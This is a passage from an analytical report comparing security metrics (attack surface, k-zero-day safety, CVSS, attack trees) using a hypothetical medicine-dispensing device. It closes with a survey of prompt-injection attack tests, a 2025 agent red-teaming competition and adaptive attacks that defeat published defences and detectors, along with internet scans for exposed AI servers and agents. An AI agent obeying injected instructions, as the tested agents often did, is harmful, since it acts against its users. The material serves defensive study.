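The test of "no larger than a nonautonomous system" uses the human service as the standard, so the quality of that service matters. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* compares conventional and AI-assisted reading, based on 249 capsule examinations. Readers found 1,339 of 1,550 lesions (86.4%) when working conventionally and 98.8% when an AI model marked suspicious areas.

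People miss more lesions when they are tired. *New Generation Express View* cites research in which experienced readers detected 20% fewer lesions after their first capsule video, and gives typical reading times of 50 to 75 minutes. *Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Outcomes Variated by the Time of the Day*, which covers 14,597 examinations of the upper gut with a conventional endoscope, found that doctors detected fewer lesions as the day went on. The paper says the doctors were probably tired, but that this explanation needs more investigation.

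The exposure metric can't account for how well a doctor or a diagnostic program performs. A doctor adds 1 to E1 whether they miss one lesion in seven or none, and whether it is their first video of the day or their fifth. A program also adds 1 regardless of its accuracy, so replacing a doctor with a program leaves the count unchanged whether the program is better or worse. Robertson and colleagues recognise that a practitioner may be badly trained or impaired and that a remote diagnostic system may perform better, but their exposure test doesn't use this information.

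They assess the quality of decisions separately, by asking whether the device could pass the examinations a medical practitioner must pass before carrying out the procedure. This standard is useful because it doesn't fall when a clinic is short of staff. It may also be stricter than actual practice, since doctors sometimes carry out procedures at the end of a long shift but don't sit their examinations then.

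Bribery fits the metric better than fatigue. A bribe is an intended hazard, and the matching weakness is the doctor, whom the list already includes. If two doctors have to agree to a release, someone who wants to harm the patient has to bribe both, and the weakness moves from E1 to E2 for wrongful actions. Replacing the doctor with a program doesn't eliminate bribery, because the people who maintain the program can also take bribes. A corrupt maintainer could affect every patient whose images the service analyses, while a corrupt doctor can harm only their own patients.

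An autonomous system's exposure can be compared with at least three baselines. The first, which Robertson and colleagues propose, is the same device with a person making the decisions. This baseline best shows what autonomy itself changes, provided that both versions have the same camera, spares and distance between the patient and whoever decides. Comparing a doctor at the bedside with a program in a distant data centre would change both the decision-maker and the distance.

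The second comparison is with what the patient would otherwise get, which might be a conventional endoscopy, a six-month wait or nothing. This comparison is more useful to a patient deciding whether to swallow the capsule. A device with an E1 of 15 may be a good choice for someone who lives hundreds of kilometres from the nearest specialist, even though it fails the first comparison.

The third baseline is good current practice, which prevents a designer from passing the test by choosing a weak comparison. A clinic with one doctor and no spare receiver has a higher E1 than a well-equipped hospital, so the first two baselines would allow a more exposed machine there. For a life-threatening output, good practice is the safer standard, because a patient gains little from a machine that is no worse than a neglected service.

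Good practice is also changing as doctors adopt AI. The controlled capsule in the 2019 paper already contained a neural network that selected which frames to send, so the doctor saw only those frames. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, a prospective study at several centres, found that AI-assisted reading was more accurate than standard reading. A designer who compares an autonomous capsule with an unaided doctor is therefore using a baseline that some hospitals have already surpassed.

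However, the assisted doctor may be a less independent check. In one trial from the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, the software cut the average reading time from 33.7 minutes to 3.8. A doctor who spends under four minutes on a video has to rely on the software to pick out the images that matter. If the software leaves out a lesion, the doctor probably won't find it, so the software is a single point of failure in the doctor-controlled service too.

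## How do other security measures count an attacker's opportunities?

Most security measures estimate something the exposure metric leaves out, such as how hard an attack would be or how much damage it would do. Some add up the points where an outsider can exchange data with a system. Others count the unknown flaws an attacker would need to exploit, score individual flaws, or estimate the resources each route to a target would require.

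The hypothetical medicine device described earlier shows how they differ. Its exposure for unwanted doses is {5, 0} if it acts on orders from the outside chain (server, login system, router and relay), and {1, 4} if a local unit must also approve each order.

### Attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs. They listed twenty features that attackers had often used against Windows and compared seven versions of Windows. A list drawn from past attacks doesn't help much with a new kind of system, so Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a method that uses only a program's own properties.

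Manadhata, Wing and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, applied this method to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two programs that transfer files between computers. They measured three dimensions separately:

- methods, the routines that receive data from outside the program or send data out
- channels, such as network connections
- data, the stored files that the program reads or writes and that an attacker might also read or write.

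Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege with which it runs, because an attacker who takes it over gains the same privilege. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must obtain. A method that runs with full control of the computer has a damage value of 5. If anyone can reach it without logging in, the effort value is 1 and the method contributes 5/1 = 5. If only a logged-in user can reach it, the effort value is 3 and the method contributes 5/3, or about 1.67.

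| Dimension | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, plain count | 107 | 119 |
| Methods, weighted | 322.0 | 392.3 |
| Channels, weighted | 1 | 1 |
| Data, plain count | 42 | 44 |
| Data, weighted | 18.9 | 17.6 |

The paper's counts and weights give a total of 322.0 for ProFTPD's methods, but the paper prints 321.9 in one place and 312.99 in another. All these totals are too low because the researchers had no tool for finding routines that receive outside data through another routine.

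Wu-FTPD has the larger method total mainly because 39 of its entries run with full privileges and need no login, compared with 27 in ProFTPD. Wu-FTPD also uses more files, but its weighted total for data is smaller because fewer of those files are accessible to every user. Manadhata and colleagues therefore consider the weights essential, and advise administrators to choose the program that is better on the dimension that concerns them most.

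They doubled and halved some of the weights, and the order never changed. But the result for data is more fragile than that test suggests. They gave logged-in access an effort value of 3. A value of 2 would keep the access levels in the same order but reverse the result, because Wu-FTPD's data total would rise to 19.6 while ProFTPD's stayed at 18.9.

Suppose the medicine device's software has eight fully privileged routines, two that anyone can reach over the network and six that require a login. Its method total is 2×5 + 6×5/3 = 20. Putting the two open routines behind the login lowers the total to 13.3, while the exposure stays at {5, 0}. Adding the local unit increases the attack surface, because the unit needs at least one routine to receive orders, but an outsider then has to corrupt two things instead of one.

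Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) consider the method slightly tailored to computers that offer network services. This matters for autonomous machines because a routine that reads a camera or a GPS receiver is an entry point, but its access rights don't indicate how easily someone could fool the sensor. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio of damage to effort to score software between 0 and 1.

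*A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) took a less formal approach. It rated cars on the entry points an attacker could reach remotely, the layout of the internal network between those entry points and the controls, and the physical functions a computer could operate. A car with its cellular connection and brakes on the same network rated worse than one with them on separate networks. The medicine device would rate badly on all three measures, because an order can travel from the internet to the actuator without an independent check.

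The survey covers the kind of isolation that a count of failures to act leaves out. It gave the 2014 Jeep Cherokee one of the worst ratings, and a year later its authors took control of one. The takeover doesn't independently test the ratings, because they chose the Jeep partly because of their survey and didn't attack a well-rated car for comparison. In *Remote survey paper (car hacking)* (2014), Valasek stressed that they hadn't physically examined the cars and had used information from the manufacturers' sites for mechanics. A summary published by IOActive, Valasek's employer, cautions that the car that looks most susceptible could have very secure code and the one that looks safest could be trivial to exploit.

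### k-zero-day safety

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) assume that nobody can tell which unknown flaws are likely to exist. Their metric, k, is the smallest number of different zero-day vulnerabilities an attacker would need to reach a target.

Their example is a network with two computers. An outsider wants full control of computer 2, which sits behind a firewall. Computer 1 accepts outside connections and runs a web server. Both computers run SSH, a program for remote logins. The outsider has three routes:

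- break into the web server on computer 1, then SSH on computer 2
- break through the firewall, then SSH on computer 2
- break into SSH on computer 1, then use the same flaw on computer 2.

The last route needs only one unknown flaw, so k is 1. If the administrator lets only approved addresses connect to SSH on computer 1, the outsider also needs a flaw in that filter, and k rises to 2. A scanner that looks for known flaws would find both versions of the network equally secure.

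The number k is roughly the position of the first non-zero entry in an exposure metric for wrongful actions. A system at {5, 0} has a k of about 1, and one at {0, 0, 10} has a k of about 3. But k counts distinct unknown flaws, not parts, so two computers with the same program count once. If an attacker can get through using only known flaws, k is 0.

The medicine device has a k of 1, because a flaw in the server alone would let an attacker forge an order. With the local unit, k is 2, unless the unit and the server share a software library with the same flaw. The actuator adds 1 to the device's E1 but doesn't affect k, because the model covers only services reachable over a network and the software that protects them.

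The score k also doesn't reflect how many routes an attacker has. A device with one fatal flaw and a device with fifty both have a k of 1, so repairing 49 of the fifty would leave the score unchanged. k also doesn't depend on how hard each flaw is to find. Wang and colleagues justify the ranking by arguing that an attacker is much less likely to have several unknown flaws available at once than to have one. This is an assumption about likelihood, like the one behind the proposed limit of zero for E1 and E2.

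Finding k exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Checking whether an attacker would need at least three unknown flaws, for example, is much easier and often sufficient. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the method also assumes a complete graph of the attacks on the network, which is hard to produce.

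### Severity scores for known flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores flaws that somebody has already found. It is maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident teams. In version 4 (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023), an analyst gives each flaw eleven basic ratings. Five concern how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, whether they have to get around protections, whether the attack needs special conditions, whether it needs an account, and whether someone other than the attacker has to do something. The other six concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the flawed system and in other systems.

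Suppose a flaw in the medicine device's login system lets anyone on the internet send a release order. The attack works remotely and needs no account, help or special conditions, so it gets the worst rating on all five questions about ease. The attacker can forge orders but can't read data or shut anything down, so only integrity gets a "high" impact rating. The resulting score is 8.7 out of 10, in the "high" band.

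This number comes from a ranking, not from adding up the ratings. FIRST's developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare the sets. They used the answers to rank the sets, then compressed the ranking into a scale from 0 to 10. A flaw's score is its set's score minus a small adjustment for any milder ratings. A flaw that scores 8 therefore ranks as more severe than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as severe. CERT/CC publishes a version that gives only the severity band.

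The score of 8.7 doesn't include the injury to the patient. The server exists only to serve the device, so the two count as one system under the scoring rules, and the basic ratings have no value for harm to a person. A hospital can add one, called "Safety", if the flaw could predictably cause major injury or death. The hospital can also lower the score if another safeguard, such as the local unit, would block the forged order. The exposure metric starts from harm to the patient, which CVSS includes only as an optional addition to the manufacturer's score.

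The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends CVSS version 3 to include safety and a flaw's age in the score. Under RVSS, the possible overdose would count toward the score from the start.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a variant for AI agents called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The analyst starts with a CVSS version 4 score, then rates ten features of the agent that could make the harm worse, such as its autonomy and its access to tools. Further adjustments reflect the current threat and any protections in place. If an AI agent chose the doses in the medicine service, the login flaw would score higher for an agent that could act without approval than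 for one that could only make suggestions.

AIVSS measures how much an agent's abilities amplify a flaw, so it does not count the agent's openings. It has also had little validation. Spektion, a security company, calls it early-stage, and *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unsigned reference page, describes formal validation of the weights as ongoing. OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal scales, whose numbers show only an order. Multiplying such numbers can give a result that looks precise but has no clear meaning.

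### How feasible is an attack?

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path they identify. One method in the standard assigns points for the time an attacker needs, their expertise, their knowledge of the product, their window of opportunity and their equipment. More points mean a harder attack. In the standard's example scale, a total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

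The same scale can compare two attacks on the medicine device, here with invented ratings. One attacker tricks a technician into revealing a password, and another forges the relay's radio signal from beside the patient.

| Factor | Stolen password | Forged radio signal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (up to a week) | 4 (up to a month) |
| Expertise | 3 (proficient) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 3 (restricted) |
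| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 4 | 27 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

The exposure metric counts the login system and the relay equally, but their feasibility ratings differ. The engineer then combines each feasibility rating with a rating of the damage.

But the rating can go out of date without any change to the device. If somebody starts selling a cheap transmitter that forges the signal automatically, the buyer needs almost no time, expertise, knowledge or special equipment. Only the 10 points for the difficult window remain, and the attack's feasibility rises from very low to high. If a device stays in a patient for ten years, its rating could go out of date several times. The Wollongong group's preference for counting weaknesses is most convincing here, because the relay was already a weakness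 before anyone sold the transmitter.

### Attack trees with costs

An attack tree, a method Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, works like a fault tree with an attacker's goal at the top. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR, and will presumably choose the cheapest, but has to complete and pay for every branch under an AND.

In an invented example, an attacker wants to release medicine when the patient shouldn't have it. Corrupting an outside part costs $2,000 for the login system, $5,000 for the router, $8,000 for the relay or $20,000 for the server. Corrupting the local unit costs $30,000, and tampering with the actuator costs $100,000. In the original design, any outside part or the actuator is enough, so the cheapest attack costs $2,000. If the local unit must agree to the release, the attacker has to corrupt it as well as an outside part, which costs at least $32,000.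 Tampering with the actuator still costs $100,000, so the cheapest attack now costs 16 times as much.

The tree also shows where money would be wasted. If the manufacturer of the original design strengthens the login system until corrupting it costs $50,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $5,000, because the attacker can attack the router instead.

Each minimal set of steps that reaches the goal in an attack tree corresponds to one of the combinations that the exposure metric counts. If every step costs 1, the cost of the cheapest attack is the position of the first non-zero entry in the exposure count. So an attack tree contains the information in an exposure count for wrongful actions, plus an estimate of what each step costs.

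Those estimates are the weak part. An attack may cost $32,000 the first time and almost nothing after that, because the attacker can reuse the tools. Spread over 10,000 patients, the initial $32,000 comes to $3.20 each. The branches also cover only attacks that somebody thought of, like the hazard lists in ordinary risk analysis.

### Do these numbers predict attacks?

Manadhata and colleagues checked their file-transfer result against three public databases of flaws. Wu-FTPD, which had the larger method total, also had more reports in each database: 1 versus 0, 4 versus 2, and 7 versus 3. These counts agree with their measure but support it only very weakly. With only two programs, a random guess would have been right half the time, and the databases overlap. A program can also collect more reports because more people examined it.

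Larger studies have examined individual products. Christopher Theisen and colleagues (2015) approximated the attack surface of Windows 8 by selecting every program file that appeared in crash reports. These made up 48.4% of the files but contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, about 19 times as many per file as the rest. *Beyond the Attack Surface* simulated an attacker's movements through the code of two open-source programs, the video tool FFmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark. The resulting scores were associated with where people found vulnerabilities after release.

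These results support the idea that flaws cluster near a program's openings. They are less useful for choosing between two products, because both studies compared parts of the same product. They also concern where flaws are, and attackers never use most flaws.

FIRST has compared CVSS scores with attempts to exploit flaws. On 1 October 2023, 80,024 of 139,473 published flaws had a version 3 score of 7 or more. Over the next 30 days, monitoring systems recorded attempts to exploit 3,166 of these high-scoring flaws (4.0%) and 686 of the others (1.2%). Attackers were therefore more than three times as likely to try a high-scoring flaw, but someone who fixed every high-scoring flaw would have fixed about 25 for each one that attackers tried.

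FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model trained on past attacks, did better. It gave 3,735 flaws at least a 10% chance of exploitation, and attackers tried to exploit 2,435 of them (65%). But it missed 37% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit, while CVSS at a threshold of 7 missed 18%. Monitoring systems mostly cover common software on the internet, so the comparison shows little about rare devices such as implants.

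Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar ones, and concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS version 2 score was no better than picking flaws at random. Whether a flaw appeared in attack tools sold on the black market was a much better guide to what to fix.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the basic CVSS score as worst-case severity without regard to the particular system, and recommends adding information about threats. The basic score is therefore not a forecast of attacks. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, tested the version 3 equation against the opinion of the experts who maintain CVSS and found a close match, but an equation that reproduces expert opinion well could still be a poor guide to what attackers will do.

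Hannes Holm, Mathias Ekstedt and Dennis Andersson (2012) compared 18 measures of whole-system security, built from CVSS data, with the time attackers took to break in, using 34 successful attacks from a cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. None of the measures accurately predicted the time, but those that used all of a system's flaws did better than those that used only the worst one. This small study is slight evidence against k, which depends only on the easiest route, and for keeping the whole list of entries, as the exposure metric does. No published study appears to have compared exposure counts with later attacks.

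The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued in 2006 that useful security metrics for software are infeasible because software is brittle. A steel safe resists a drill for roughly the time its maker measured, but a program may resist every attack for years and then fail in a second once somebody finds one flaw. That person can then share the method with anyone. No earlier measurement would show how close the program was to failing. Vilhelm Verendel (2009) reviewed 90 papers on quantified security and found that researchers had rarely tested whether their numbers represented security in real use.

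Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can measure unknown flaws, and claim only to rank networks. Ranking still requires some assumptions, though weaker ones. Two flaws in carelessly written programs may be easier to find than one in a program that experts have examined for years, so a network with a k of 2 may be easier to break into than one with a k of 1. An exposure count that compares different products has the same problem.

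Bellovin's objection is much weaker when a designer compares two versions of the same device. If one version has an extra opening and the two are otherwise identical, every attack on the simpler version also works on the other, whatever unknown flaws they contain, so the designer can rank them without predicting anything. If the change also adds a part, such as the local unit, the designer has to judge whether the new part's flaws could outweigh its protection.

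| Measure | Needs | Counts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure metric | A diagram of every part and link the output depends on | The smallest combinations of failures that spoil the output | How hard or likely each failure is |
| Attack surface | The program's code, privileges and access rights | Openings for data, weighted by damage and effort | Backups and independent checks |
| Valasek and Miller's car survey | Technical information from manufacturers | Remote entry points, network layout and controllable functions | The quality of the code |
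| k-zero-day safety | A map of services and connections | The fewest unknown flaws an attacker needs | The number of routes and the difficulty of each flaw |
| CVSS version 4 | A known flaw | Ease of exploitation and severity | Unknown flaws and the system's overall design |
| RVSS and AIVSS | A flaw, plus facts about the robot or agent | Severity, adjusted for safety or autonomy | Openings with no identified flaw |
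| ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility rating | A specific attack path | Time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment | Later changes in attackers' tools |
| Attack tree with costs | A list of attacks and their estimated costs | The cheapest route to a goal | Attacks that nobody listed |

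## What do attack tests and internet scans show?

Attack tests measure how often attackers succeed against a working system, and internet scans count how many systems strangers can reach. An analyst can count a system's exposure from a drawing of it, but tests and scans require a system that already exists. Most of the recent results concern AI agents, which read material from outsiders and can act on it.

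### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test. Researchers test an AI agent for prompt injection by giving it an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, and hiding hostile instructions in something it will read. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a standard set of such tests, with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat.

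When the agent finishes, a program checks what has changed in the simulation, for example whether an email was sent or money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids the errors a language model can make as a judge. The AgentDojo paper describes its own attacks as relatively simple, so a low attack success rate on the original set is little evidence that an agent is safe against a determined attacker.

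An attack test's success rate depends heavily on the test's design. The attacks may come from a fixed list of old messages, a program that rewrites a message until it works, or a person competing for prize money. Success may mean that the agent transferred money, or only that it printed a certain phrase. The testers may allow one try or hundreds. The agent's tools matter too, because an agent that can't send email can't leak a file by email, even if a message fools it. A success rate is hard to interpret without these details, as is an exposure figure without a service level.

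### Why repeated tries matter

An attacker seldom has to stop after one failure. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per try, 100 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
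| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Another email costs an attacker almost nothing, so the last column is often the one that matters.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, one of which obeys every hostile message while the other 99 obey none. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends 100 messages to one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1% chance of success. Later attempts also fail if a defender blocks the sender after a few odd messages. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, and can then reuse a successful message on every agent with the same weakness.

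In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tested repeated attacks on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the institute repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on each try, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to reach than others.

### The 2025 agent-attack competition

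The most extensive public data on human attackers comes from a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents in 44 simulated scenarios. The agents used 22 language models, and participants didn't know which one they were attacking.

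An attack succeeded if it made the agent break a particular rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. AI judges gave quick first verdicts, and human experts could review appeals. About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 successes, a rate of roughly 3.4%. The competition's headline success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts.

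Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in data the agent would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The scenarios and the participants' choices differed between the two routes, so the route may not explain the whole gap. Even so, these results are a good reason to count every source an agent reads, not only the people who can give it orders.

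Every model broke every type of rule that the participants targeted. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the set contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

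Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One reusable message succeeded in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on two models from other developers. Before counting one agent as an independent check on another, an analyst should therefore test whether a single message can defeat both.

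Developers have replaced most of the models tested in the 2025 competition, so its percentages are poor estimates for current agents. Later models would need new tests even if they are more capable, because a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack in the competition.

### Attacks adapted to each defence

A defence can score well because the test was easy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the designers' own tests, attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned an attack for each defence. Some attacks came from programs that improved a message step by step, and others from more than 500 people in an online competition. Against most of the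 defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on its task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence trains the model to resist injections. The fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and an adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time.

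Four of the defences were detectors, separate programs that try to recognise hostile messages. The most resistant let through 71% of the adapted attacks. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, because Nasr and colleagues could find messages that passed all of them and also fooled the model.

An analyst therefore shouldn't count a model's resistance and a detector as separate barriers if one message can defeat both. The results also support the earlier rule of ignoring any barrier whose success depends on the attacker's wording.

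Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Knowing how a defence worked also helped. Against one defence, the attacking program succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it had full details. Most real attackers will have less time and information, so the success rates in these tests don't forecast how often real attacks will succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks.

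They also warn against ranking the 12 defences by these percentages, since they tested each one on the kind of task its designers had used. On a selected subset of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every case and the automated search in 69%. This compares the combined efforts of many people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

### Developers' own figures

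AI developers publish some of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows that the success of attacks depends heavily on the agent's environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 tries, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1%. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded even without the safeguards.

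If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in virtually every scenario well before the 200th try. They failed in about a fifth, so the scenarios must have differed in difficulty. The percentages after 200 tries are consistent with a set of only 14 scenarios, in which one more success would add about seven percentage points.

These are Anthropic's own figures for a model that newer ones have replaced. Anthropic chose the scenarios and which results to publish. A rival with a lower percentage on its own scenarios wouldn't necessarily have a safer model. The 17.8% also doesn't show an improvement on the competition's 27.1% for indirect attacks, because the attackers, scenarios and units of counting all differed.

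Giving every model in a competition the same scenarios makes comparison fairer, though still imperfect. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers caution that this may have inflated its success rate.

### The first scans for robots

An internet scan sends a short message to many addresses and records which ones reply as a particular program would. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues used one in *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) to look for the Robot Operating System, software that many research robots run. Its designers deliberately left out security features, so its central program trusts anyone who connects.

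The team scanned about 3.7 billion addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018. They looked for computers that answered on the software's usual port, excluding those that seemed to answer on every port. They then confirmed that the reply came from the right program and asked it for a list of its data channels. They took control of only one robot, at an American university, with its owners' permission. They could see through its camera and move it remotely.

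The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 installations, but only 19, 13 and 12 of them appeared to be robots with both sensors and moving parts. Many of the others were simulators or installations with nothing attached. The smaller figures are approximate, because DeMarinis and colleagues identified robots from the names of the data channels and didn't check for real hardware.

Two of the robots, a drone and a two-armed industrial robot called Baxter, belonged to the researchers' own university group. Nobody had meant to put either on the public internet. The scan found an opening that a count based on the group's own understanding of its equipment would have missed.

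### Recent scans for models, tools and agents

Ollama is a program that lets people run language models on their own computers. It has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach an Ollama server can use it. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026) scanned for such servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. The number they found each day rose from 10,473 to 16,059, with a higher peak in April 2025.

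Over the whole year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses, 26.4% of them on one day only. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 over 293 days and saw 36% of them only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of its observations. These totals include every address that appeared over a long period, whereas Xu and colleagues found about 13,000 on an average day. The totals also count addresses rather than machines, so a server that changes its address counts twice.

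More than 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan listed their models as able to call tools, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. But in Ollama, the program that calls the model normally supplies and runs the tools. The listing therefore shows only that the model can generate tool calls, and a stranger who reaches the server may find no tools there.

Repeated scans can also show whether owners repair a weakness. For five security fixes, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses still running older versions. At most 2.9% of those addresses had upgraded by the end of the study. The share of old versions fell sharply for some fixes, but mainly because old servers disappeared and newer ones replaced them. Just two scans, one at the start and one at the end, would have made it look as if many owners had installed the fixes.

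Other scans look for servers that give AI agents their tools. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to files, databases and other services. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reported 12,520 open MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 servers by 6 May. Censys had started scanning for them only on 24 April, so part of the increase probably came from finding servers that were already online.

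Studies that used a different method to confirm each server found far fewer. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices, but only 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) drew on eleven sources and confirmed 640 servers in July 2026. One of Padilla's scans confirmed 464 servers, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later.

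The results on login checks are also easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of live servers offered their tools without any authentication. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the servers tested lacked OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's account with another. The two figures can't be compared directly, because a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, another 29% of servers used keys or similar tokens, so about 70% in total lacked OAuth.

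The clearest example for agents themselves is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can use email, calendars and smart-home devices. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 publicly reachable copies on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 observed between 27 January and 8 February. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies on 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of about 500,000 in late March.

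These figures can't be combined to show growth because they were measured differently. One covers a single day, another covers almost two weeks, and the SecurityScorecard total would be nearly a third lower if it counted addresses instead of copies. The report of 500,000 is also second-hand. A trend is more convincing when all the counts come from one organisation. Censys found AI services at 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive), though that category is much broader than agents.

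### Reachable systems and hidden ones

A system that answers a scan may be harmless. Most of the OpenClaw copies that Censys found required a secret token to use. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the MCP servers without authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one server intended for internal use let anyone read more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

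A system may also be a decoy that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Censys found an MCP server that was labeled as a company's production system and offered database settings and what looked like many secret keys. None of the data appeared genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a decoy or a fabricated test. About 90 other services listed tools for running commands on the host computer. Censys didn't try the tools, so it couldn't tell how many worked.

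Scans also miss systems. Xu and colleagues scanned only Ollama's usual port on IPv4 addresses, so they couldn't see servers on other ports, on newer IPv6 addresses or behind firewalls. Some OpenClaw users reportedly reach their assistants through tunnels, which are connections that the assistant's computer opens from inside its own network. The remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dogs also used a tunnel, so a scan of public addresses would not have revealed the robots.

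Outsiders can manipulate an agent even if they can't connect to it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw could encounter hostile instructions in files, photos or search results. A firewall that blocks every incoming connection doesn't prevent this, because the agent fetches the material itself. An internet scan doesn't count an agent behind such a firewall, so the scan's total leaves out some agents that outsiders can manipulate.

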